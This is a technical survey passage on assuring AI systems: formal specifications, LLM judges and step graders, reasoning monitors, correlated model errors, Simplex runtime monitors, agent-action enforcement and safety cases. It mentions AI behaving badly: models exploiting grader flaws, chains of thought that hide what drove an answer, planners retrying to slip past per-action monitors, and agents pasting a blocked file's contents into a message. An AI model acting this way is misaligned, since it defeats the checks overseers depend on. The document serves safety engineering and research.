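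Translation into logic can also go wrong, as it did with "for some" and "for all". To catch such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues rely on people to audit the result, and on translating the formal text back into ordinary language to see whether the meaning has changed. They would build long specifications from parts that people have checked. This is probably the best available answer where the specification is much shorter than the system. But translating back will miss an error if the translator makes the same mistake in both directions, and people who have checked every part may still misjudge how the parts combine.

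The hardest objection concerns the world model. Roads, patients and economies may be too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

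(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million and a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. The guarantee for one hour is then only about 96.5%. For one failure in a billion hours, ε would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion. The true risk may be far lower than the formula gives, since most errors in the model would do no harm. But somebody has to justify the value of ε, and for a road full of people this means observing how often the model is wrong. The 3/n rule then applies again, so the testing would still take billions of hours.

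Engineers can avoid probabilities by modelling everything that other people might do. This works well for a robot behind a fence. On a motorway, however, another driver could swerve into the car at any moment, so no car can be proved safe if the model allows every possible movement. If engineers exclude some movements, they are assuming that drivers will not make them.

A further reply is that an AI system that could reliably carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a system might succeed by correcting its course as it went, without an accurate model of the whole plan. Even if it had one, the model might be encoded in its parameters in a form no auditor could read.

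Their best point is that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then dispute a stated assumption, and sensors can check for signs that it has failed, so that a simpler backup system can take over. Testing a car for a million miles also assumes that the next million will be similar, but the method doesn't require testers to state in what respects.

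The agenda does not depend on its most ambitious examples. Dalrymple and colleagues point to smaller goals that need little or no model of human behaviour, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. A DNA synthesiser that provably refuses every sequence on a fixed list is a similar goal, and engineers could specify it today. Refusing every sequence that could harm people would require a reliable model of human biology, which a proof cannot supply.

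## Checking reasoning with other learned models

Nobody can write a formal specification for most of what people ask language models to do, such as summarising a patient's history, so developers often use other learned models to check the reasoning. These checkers can judge ordinary text, but they can be wrong, so their value depends on how many errors they miss and how much sound reasoning they reject.

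### Asking the same model again

Self-consistency is the simplest method. A model answers the same question several times, choosing at random among likely next words so that its chains of thought differ, and a program returns the most common final answer. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) tested self-consistency on three small models, with 20 attempts per question, and found that it often did worse than a single chain of thought.

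Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it makes a mistake more likely if the model makes it in most attempts. Suppose a model gives the same wrong dose in 60% of its attempts and the right dose in the rest. A vote of five attempts is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 attempts is wrong about 98% of the time. Voting also compares only final answers, so it doesn't check whether any of the reasoning was valid.

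### A second model as judge

A developer can instead give another model the question and the answer and ask it to judge the answer. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gives a typical instruction. The judging model must read the solution from the beginning, check that each step is correct and follows from the earlier ones, and stop at the first step that fails. It must then quote any faulty step, explain the error, and mark the solution correct or incorrect.

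Models used as judges tend to accept the mistakes they would make themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions, each time using one strong model as the judge and its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as right. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

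### Grading each step

Developers can also train a model specifically to grade reasoning. An outcome grader gives one verdict on the whole solution, while a step grader gives a verdict on every step. Some step graders write out their reasons before each verdict, as in *ScalePRM* (2025).

Large-scale step grading began at OpenAI with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict these labels. This grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. For example, three steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of about 0.38.

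To test the grader, Lightman and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each of 500 problems and kept the solution the grader scored highest for each problem. These solutions had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, the step grader picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

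In a smaller experiment, labels were about 2.6 times as useful when most of the labelled solutions were wrong but convincing as when the solutions were chosen at random. The test scores don't measure how often the grader catches an invalid step, because a grader can pick a correct solution out of hundreds and still accept many bad ones when it sees them one at a time.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that step graders learn from imperfect labels, and that a model trained to score well with a grader can exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions recent work in which the labels come from formal verification tools instead of people. This should make the labels more accurate, but the grader's verdicts are still predictions, not proofs.

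### Finding the first wrong step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured error detection directly in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which asked for a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and judged 42% of them wrong, including steps that relied on an earlier mistake.

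The researchers then asked 29 checkers to name the first wrong step in each solution, or to report that there was none. Let T be the share of correct solutions that a checker passes, and N the share of faulty solutions in which it names the right step. The score is

2TN / (T + N)

which is low if either share is low. The table also gives scores for the easier task of deciding whether a solution contains any mistake at all.

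| Checker | First wrong step | Any mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (step grader) | 37.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 28.2 |

Weak checkers failed because they passed nearly every step. Llama's published results are consistent with a model that passes about 98% of correct solutions and finds the first error in about 1% of faulty ones. Such a model would score about 98% on a test set of only correct solutions, despite missing almost all errors in faulty ones.

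The Qwen model was the best of the trained step graders. It scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older test with easier problems, but less than half that on this test. GPT-5 has had several successors since this test, and they may well score higher. The fall in Qwen's score still suggests that a checker can do much worse on material harder than its developers tested it on.

### Monitoring a chain as the model writes it

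*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) describes a monitor that checks each step of a model's reasoning as it appears, so that faulty reasoning can be stopped before the answer is finished. A program splits the text at blank lines and sends each new step, with the question and all earlier steps, to a second, ordinary language model. The second model returns a verdict, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty words and an explanation. If it reports an error, the program halts the first model.

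The monitor's instructions list nine types of error:

- in reading the question: misinterpretation, missing constraints, and wrong translation into symbols
- in carrying out the steps: logical fallacy, miscalculation, and contradiction
- in managing the process: going in circles, drifting off the goal, and concluding too early

They also tell it to ignore guesses and questions, since a model may reasonably consider an idea and then reject it.

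The best version of the monitor, using Gemini 3 Flash, found the first bad step in 87.1% of 450 faulty chains. Without the list of error types, the same model found it in 63.1%. A step grader with 7 billion parameters found it in 68.0%, and an older method that prompts GPT-4o to look for hallucinations found it in 36.2%. On 193 correct chains, the monitor raised two false alarms, the step grader seven, and the GPT-4o method 163. Because there were so few correct chains, the monitor's actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

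Wang and colleagues say they drew 50 chains from each of six data sets, which would make 300. But the scores fit 50 chains for each of the nine error types, so the 87.1% average gives every type equal weight, however often it occurs in practice. This may not matter much overall, because logical fallacies and miscalculations together made up 60% of the errors in ordinary competition mathematics, and the monitor found 100% of logical fallacies and 92% of miscalculations.

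The serious weakness is in finding missing constraints. The best version overall found only 42% of them, and no version found more than 52%. If a model overlooks a prescribing rule that sets a lower limit for children with kidney disease, the dose can be dangerous even if every later step is valid. Safety rules are often conditions like this one.

The monitor also depends on the layout of the text. When one model got stuck in a loop without blank lines, the monitor received the whole loop as a single step and increased the total time from 42 to 50 seconds.

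### Checking premises before using them

Audit-of-Understanding has a model check its premises before answering. The model first lists the facts it needs to answer a question. It then labels each one as supported or missing, using only the question and what clearly follows from it. Finally, it answers from the supported facts alone.

Suppose a user asks how much medicine a 20 kg child should get at each dose, but gives only the daily dose of 30 mg per kilogram. The model might list three premises: the rate, the weight, and a division into two equal doses. The audit should mark the division as missing from the question. The model should then answer that the child needs 600 mg a day, and that the size of each dose depends on the number of doses per day.

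Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that no unsupported premise can enter the reasoning if the audit is perfect. This is close to true by definition, and it assumes that the answer depends only on the approved premises, which instructing a language model to use only those premises cannot ensure. Their bound for an imperfect audit is more informative. If a question needs five premises, each has a 10% chance of being unsupported, and the auditor wrongly approves 20% of unsupported ones, then wrongly approved premises add at most 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points to the risk of error, and wrongly rejected premises can add more.

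The tests did not measure how often the auditor errs. They recorded only final answers to school mathematics problems. One small model, Mistral-7B, scored 48%, 64% and 74% on three problem sets, 4 to 8 points better than with an ordinary chain of thought, but gains were smaller for a more capable model. The same model lists the premises and audits them, so it may leave a premise it has overlooked off the list.

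The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received so many plausible but false AI-written reports of security flaws that only about 5% of submissions were valid by mid-2025. In January 2026 the project announced that it would end its rewards for reports. To check such reports, *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes breaking each claim into the conditions that must all hold for it to be true. Its Deductive Coverage Score is the share of conditions for which the report gives concrete evidence, such as a specific line of code or a record of the program running.

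For a typical memory flaw, an expert might list four conditions: an attacker can supply the data, the data reach a dangerous operation unfiltered, the operation can run under realistic circumstances, and the memory set aside is too small. A report with evidence for three of them scores 0.75. This does not mean that the claim is 75% likely to be true, because there is no flaw if the fourth condition is false. A list of the conditions that lack evidence is more useful, since a reviewer still has to check them. The score also reflects only whether evidence is present, so someone must still confirm that the cited code exists and does what the report claims. Ding and colleagues report no test of the score and no error rates.

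### From error rates to alarms

The share of a checker's alarms that are true depends on how common invalid reasoning is, as well as on the checker's error rates. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers rest on invalid reasoning, and a checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about 27% of its alarms are true.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
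|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Valid | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

If reviewers correctly deal with all 67 flagged answers, the share of invalid answers among the rest falls from 2% to about 0.2%. But only 18 of the 67 flagged answers (27%) are actually invalid, and the checker misses two other invalid answers. These assumed rates are slightly better than GPT-5's average on whole solutions in *Hard2Verify*.

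As the first model improves, a larger share of the checker's alarms are false. With two invalid answers in 1,000, the same checker would raise about 50 false alarms for every two true ones, and reviewers might start dismissing alarms. Whether the false-alarm rate applies to a whole answer or to each step also matters. A checker that wrongly flags each correct step independently 5% of the time would flag at least one step in 92% of correct 50-step chains.

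### Whether checkers share the errors they look for

The main objection to learned checkers is that they are trained on much the same data as the models they check, and so make the same mistakes. Measurements strongly support the claim that models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

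Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low standard for comparison. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore used other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs still shared more failures than these estimates predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help reduce shared failures, though the study shows only an association.

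Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task at the centre of this subject: deciding whether a statement follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. He used nine models from seven families. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they agreed unanimously they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0%, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%.

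Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But other tasks give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges comparing the quality of responses provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the models was right.

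A second checker helps much less if its errors are correlated with the first's. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose a hospital adds a second checker with the same error rates and reviews every answer that either checker flags. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1% of the 20 invalid answers, leaving 0.2 undetected on average. With a correlation of 0.391, both would miss 0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5%, leaving 0.9. If the false alarms are equally correlated, their number rises from 49 with one checker to about 77 with two.

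None of these studies shows that shared training data cause the shared errors. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models of the same company, design or size, but models may also fail on the same question because it is hard or its official answer is wrong. Whatever the cause, a certifier who relies on a catch rate measured on one model's errors may overestimate the share of errors the checker will catch in another model, particularly one closely related to the checker.

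Adding a different kind of evidence can help more than adding another model. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of seven models judged computer programs. Replacing one model's vote with the result of running some tests on the program improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points in cases where the panel had split four to three. The tests helped even though the estimated number of independent votes did not measurably change.

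### When the written chain is not the real one

All these methods except voting on final answers examine the written reasoning, so they can establish less when the chain of thought is unfaithful. How much this matters depends on the kind of answer. If the premises of a dose calculation are true and every written step is valid, the dose is right, even if the model recalled it from its training text.

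But most reasons given in ordinary language do not prove their conclusions. Suppose a model rates a patient as low risk and cites her age and normal blood pressure, but it actually based the rating on a remark in her notes that she often complains. Both stated facts may be true and the argument may seem reasonable, so a checker that reads only the text would find no error. This is a realistic concern, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only a quarter of the hints that had changed its answers in Anthropic's test.

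Even in the dose calculation, the check covers only one answer. If the model recalled the dose instead of calculating it, its flawless text is little evidence that it would get the dose right for a patient of a different weight.

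## Runtime monitors and verified fallback controllers

A safeguard can stop a dangerous action without examining the reasoning behind it. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A program called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled its wings and pulled it out of the dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a guide to such programs, opens with this rescue.

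Auto GCAS is a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system's inputs, state or proposed actions during operation and can block or override them. The same design works whether a person or a neural network is flying. If the monitor is sound, engineers can rule out the danger it covers without certifying the controller's training data. They can also retrain the controller without repeating the safety argument, whereas if the argument relied on a count of failure-free tests, retraining would restart the count. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself.

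### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. It pairs an unverified controller with a fallback controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify by formal proof. At every check, the system goes through these steps:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. The monitor works out which states the action could lead to before the next check.
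3. If the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the monitor allows the action.
4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

The third step uses the idea of a recoverable state, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines as one from which the system will stay within its safety limits for as long as the fallback controller runs. A system can be within those limits but already unrecoverable, as in Hobbs and colleagues' example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which can no longer stop in time. According to *Certified Control* (2021), Simplex switches controllers at the edge of the recoverable region.

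### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback controller needs 0.5 seconds to act and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

The monitor must hand over to the fallback controller before the gap is shorter than this distance. If it hands over at 30 m, the car covers 10 m before braking, brakes for the remaining 20 m and hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h, even though the controller works correctly.

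The monitor also needs a margin because it doesn't check continuously. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the recoverable region according to how fast the state can change between checks. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could travel 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. It would then need 44.5 m to stop, so the monitor should forbid full acceleration once the gap is below about 46.5 m.

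These figures hold only if the car can brake at 6 m/s². On ice it might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 110 m to stop, so a monitor still set for 6 m/s² would switch to the fallback controller far too late. The monitor and the fallback controller must also keep running when other parts of the system fail, so engineers have to isolate them from those parts.

It can be difficult to prove in advance that a fallback controller works from every state in a region. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

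### Filters and shields

Simplex replaces the whole command, which can make a car brake abruptly. A control-barrier filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. It tracks a margin, such as the gap minus the stopping distance, and limits how fast that margin may shrink, with a stricter limit as the margin gets smaller.

Suppose the filter lets the margin shrink by at most half its current value per second. At 20 m/s, the car loses 20 m of margin every second. With 40 m of margin left, the filter lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate. With 10 m left, the margin may shrink by only 5 m per second, so the filter makes the car slow down.

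A shield does a similar job for systems that choose from a list of actions, such as a robot moving between squares on a warehouse floor. It removes the unsafe actions from the list, and the learned controller chooses from the rest. Developers also use shields during reinforcement learning to stop the system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error.

### When the argument can rest on the monitor

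Engineers can retrain or replace a controller freely only if the monitor's guarantee holds for every possible controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026; September draft) works out when a guarantee holds this broadly and shows that a common way of certifying monitors violates the condition.

In that method, the monitor tests each proposed action separately, and engineers certify that it accepts at most, say, 5% of unsafe actions. But planners based on language models often try again after a rejection. If every proposal is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% after fifty. If the errors are not independent, the chance after ten attempts can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

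The monitor should instead certify a whole set of permitted actions at once, with at most a 5% chance that the set contains any unsafe action. The planner can then retry any number of times, or even search for weaknesses in the monitor, without raising the chance of an unsafe action above 5% for that decision. Wan and colleagues prove that a bound of this kind holds for every planner if and only if the monitor meets this condition.

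To guarantee the safety of the whole system, engineers also need a reliable fallback and a monitor that the controller cannot bypass. A rule that waived the check whenever the model output a high confidence score would let the controller bypass the monitor.

In the braking example, suppose a sensor measures the gap as 50 m, with an error of up to 5 m. The monitor should allow only actions that are safe at every gap from 45 m to 55 m. At 45 m, continuing at 20 m/s for another 0.1 seconds would leave 43 m, which is too little, so the fallback controller takes over. The monitor's calculation doesn't depend on how many proposals the planner has made.

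The remaining risk comes from sensor error and from the assumptions in the proof of the fallback controller. If the sensor's error exceeds 5 m on at most one trip in 10,000, and the proof's assumptions fail on at most one trip in 100,000, the car breaks its safety limit on at most 1.1 trips in 10,000. This bound holds for any planner, including one trained on bad data.

### Language-model planners and tool-using agents

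Researchers now want to apply the same design to language models that direct robots or operate software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, uses Simplex during operation to enforce limits that engineers set earlier through testing and proof.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent needs three layers of checks because the information they require becomes available at different times. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Before the robot moves, the first layer compares its plan with the instructions and rejects a plan that leaves out the water. The second uses current sensor data to block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is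 under way. The third enforces limits on the robot's motion, much like the braking monitor.

If each layer's guarantee holds 99% of the time, all three hold at once at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. The design has been proposed but not tested. Its first layer needs a reliable way to turn informal instructions into rules that a program can check, which Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem.

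For agents that use software tools, Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by approving or blocking each action before it happens. Consider an assistant that can send email and transfer money:

- A program can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient exactly, by keeping a running total.
- It can equally enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.
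- It can enforce a ban on emailing personal data to strangers only as well as it can recognise personal data. That takes a judgement about meaning, which usually falls to a learned checker that can be wrong.
- It cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Once the payment has gone out, the monitor can't make the assistant confirm it, and blocking the payment would also stop assistants that would have confirmed.

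In general, a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if each violation occurs at a definite point and blocking the next action would have prevented it. Ray also warns that blocking an action changes what the agent does next. An assistant blocked from sending a file might paste its contents into a message instead. Error rates measured without the monitor may therefore not apply with it. Setting the monitor's threshold from known violations can limit the share of violations it misses, but in hard cases it can meet that limit only by blocking every action.

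A model that gives industrial advice can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a dangerous response. For example, it might recognise that a reactor is losing cooling but base its recommendation on a faulty flow reading. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, and counts holding, verifying or calling a person as valid actions. The tool tests models before use and does not monitor a running plant.

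### What a car's monitor can know

A monitor can protect a system only if it can determine what state the system is in. Chambers objects that a car has no simple instruments for its monitor to read, because interpreting video or lidar takes AI. If the monitor depends on learned perception, safety still depends on trusting a learned system.

Unlike video, lidar does not always need AI to interpret it. *Perception Simplex* (2022) places a conventional geometric program beside a learned driving system. The program uses lidar to detect obstacles without identifying them. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the car might hit, the program stops the car.

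Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, whose co-authors include Sha, describe the condition under which detection is guaranteed. An obstacle of height y at distance x must satisfy

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. To illustrate, let k be 0.01 and b be 0.1 m. At 43 m the program is then certain to detect only obstacles at least 53 cm high. For an obstacle 30 cm high, perhaps a person lying on the road, the guarantee reaches only 20 m. With the braking figures used earlier, the car must stay below about 46 km/h to be sure of stopping in that distance.

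This guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It would not have covered the pedestrian whom another car threw into the path of the Cruise robotaxi. Geometry also can't show whether a school bus is loading children. Chambers's objection still applies to rules that depend on what an object is or what it will do next.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any monitor with imperfect information. Suppose a monitor must tell a clear road from one with an obstacle. Let α be the chance that it lets the car drive on when there is an obstacle, and β the chance that it refuses when the road is clear. Let δ measure how far the sensor data differ between the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they are always distinguishable. Then

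α + β + δ ≥ 1

In fog that reduces δ to 0.1, a monitor that misses at most 1% of obstacles must refuse to drive on at least 89% of clear roads. A better algorithm cannot avoid this, but engineers can fit better sensors, keep the car off the road in fog, or choose an action that is safe whether or not there is an obstacle, such as driving slowly enough to stop in time.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose a learned driving system misses one obstacle in 1,000, and its monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, one obstacle in 100,000 gets past both. But the failures are often not independent. In a common-cause failure, one fault or condition defeats several safeguards at once, as low sun might if both systems use cameras.

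The combined failure rate depends on how often the monitor misses the same obstacles as the driving system. If these are harder to see than most, the monitor might miss one in ten of them, and the combined rate rises to one in 10,000. If the monitor misses all of them, the combined rate is one in 1,000 and the monitor adds nothing, even though it still misses only one in 100 obstacles overall. By the 3/n rule, confirming a combined rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 obstacles without a joint failure.

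Different sensors and methods make shared failures less likely. A geometric lidar program does not share a camera network's training data, although heavy rain could still impair both sensors. Making two language models fail independently is much harder. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), which uses panels of models to approve changes to cloud computing systems, treats the errors of models from the same family as highly correlated unless there is better evidence.

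Engineers can be tempted to make a monitor less disruptive by letting it depend partly on the learned system it checks. *Perception Simplex* treats an obstacle anywhere in its field of view as a reason to brake. To reduce the braking, Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. The monitor then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only eases off the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

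They prove that this preserves the original guarantee when obstacle detection is the only learned function that fails. They also show that the monitor must not use any output on which the obstacle detector depends, because an error in that output could make both fail.

In Bansal and colleagues' main experiment, however, the lane estimates and obstacle detections came from the same learned driving model and the same sensors. A fault in the model could corrupt both, and the car might then ignore an obstacle directly ahead. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee excludes such double faults, and that when one occurs, the new design can be riskier than the old one. They consider lane detection mature enough to rely on, but a certifier would need evidence of how often the two functions fail together.

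### Adelard's monitors and the price of stopping

Adelard describes a monitor architecture for nuclear plants based on three regions. In the safe region, the system cannot cause harm. In the effective region, specifications and tests indicate that it works properly. The operational envelope covers the conditions expected in normal use and should lie inside both other regions. A system that leaves the envelope may recover without help if it is still safe and effective, but the monitor must intervene if it loses either property.

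Adelard describes three types of monitor:

- Environment monitors check that inputs and surroundings are within the specified range.
- Health monitors look for signs of trouble inside the model, such as low confidence. Adelard considers their effectiveness limited, because they are nearly always part of the model they are checking or dependent on its outputs.
- Behaviour monitors check outputs against fixed limits, for example by preventing a valve from opening too far.

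Environment monitors face a version of Chambers's problem. A program can easily check whether a temperature is within limits, but checking whether an image resembles the training data is much harder. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for this. Operators can instead change the surroundings. For example, if a camera system works only in good light, the operator can install lamps and a light meter so that the monitor can simply check the meter's reading.

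A fenced area for a robot works the same way. It restricts what the robot can do, but the monitor needs much less information about the world. Adelard notes that tight limits on a learned system make it easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using it.

Adelard also observes that if a conventional program could compute the right output for every input, engineers would use it instead of the AI. This rules out a monitor that always determines the best action, but the braking monitor only has to determine whether the car can still stop. The fallback is a more serious problem, because there may be no conventional program that can take over the AI's task. Adelard therefore expects the system to hand over to a person in most cases.

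Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it reduces availability, the share of time in which the system does its job. In *Perception Simplex*, the vehicle does not continue its journey until the fault has been dealt with. Waymo's service lost availability in this way during the San Francisco power cut.

Stopping can also be dangerous, as the rear-end crashes into stationary test cars in Goodall's data suggest. An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so Auto GCAS pulls it up to keep it flying. For each system, engineers have to find a state it can reach quickly and stay in safely.

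### When human supervision works

Adelard distinguishes three ways of keeping people in control. The system can act only on request, a person can approve its key decisions, or a person can watch it and intervene when necessary. Adelard considers approval the most realistic option for nuclear plants, but unsuitable for decisions that a system has to make very quickly.

In the braking example, a supervisor who took only Exponent's minimum of 1.1 seconds to react would need about 55 m to stop the car from 20 m/s. A supervisor who first had to work out what was happening would need much more. An automatic fallback therefore has to make the emergency stop, and a person can then decide whether it is safe to continue, as Koopman wanted for the Cruise car.

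With more time, people can be a useful safeguard, but Adelard sets demanding conditions. Operators must be able to notice that something is wrong, investigate it, limit the harm and return the system to a trusted state. They need records of what the AI did and which data it used, and enough skill to do the task themselves with conventional tools. An organisation undermines these conditions if it introduces AI to employ less skilled staff or to get more work out of each operator.

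Even a skilled operator may miss a false output that looks plausible. Adelard adds that current AI systems can't give meaningful explanations of their outputs, so asking for reasons may not help. Operators may also trust a system too much after a long run of good results, or ignore its warnings after many false alarms.

According to He and Yu, people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. A monitor can reduce that load by deciding the requests that exact rules cover, such as transfers below a daily limit, and sending people only those that need judgement.

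## Assurance cases and safety standards

A hospital that wants to use an AI dosing assistant may have test results, an audit of the training data, a program that blocks excessive doses, and pharmacists who approve prescriptions. Someone has to decide whether these make the assistant safe enough to use. Engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as being acceptably safe, in a stated setting. When the property is safety, they usually call it a safety case.

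The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators set the goal and left developers to show how they met it. The offshore oil and rail industries later adopted safety cases after their own major accidents.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, for example that the assistant never proposes more than 30 mg per kilogram. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects them in steps. Each step justifies one claim from evidence or from smaller claims, and the last step justifies the top claim.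 A real case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

Each step of reasoning in an assurance case can fail because a premise is false or because the conclusion does not follow. The argument "The assistant made no errors in 300 tests, so it makes no errors" fails in the second way, even if every test result is genuine.

### A case for a dosing assistant

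Suppose the assistant reads a doctor's notes and proposes a daily dose of a medicine normally given at 30 mg per kilogram. Children with kidney disease need less, and the notes may mention the disease only in passing. A conventional program blocks any proposal above 30 mg per kilogram, and a pharmacist reviews the rest.

The top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for children on one ward. The hospital requires, among other things, that overlooked kidney disease cause at most one overdose per 100,000 prescriptions. The figures here are invented.

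| Claim | Evidence | What good training data contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The dosing rules are right for these children | Review by specialists | Nothing |
| The training examples are correct and cover the ward's patients | Audit of the data | Direct support |
| The assistant overlooks kidney disease in at most 1% of the notes that mention it | 300 new notes, none overlooked | A reason to expect a good result |
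| The program blocks every proposal above 30 mg per kilogram | Formal proof, checks of the recorded weights | Nothing |
| Pharmacists catch at least four in five of the cases the assistant overlooks | Trial with planted errors | Nothing |

If one prescription in 200 is for a child with kidney disease, the expected rate of overdoses from this cause is at most

1/200 × 1/100 × 1/5 = 1/100,000

The data audit cannot replace the test on 300 notes, because the assistant might have learned to reduce the dose whenever a note comes from the kidney clinic. That rule could fit every training example and still fail when a doctor outside that clinic writes that a child has kidney disease.

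The claim about the pharmacists is the weakest, because an unclear note could cause both them and the assistant to miss the same problem, which is a common-cause failure. If the pharmacists catch only half of the overlooked cases, the rate rises to one in 40,000. Good evidence is hard to collect, because the assistant overlooked nothing in 300 tests, which leaves no real misses to test the pharmacists on. The hospital has to plant errors instead, and these may be easier to spot than real ones.

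### York's requirements for data

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Their 2021 guidance has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and part of the safety argument.

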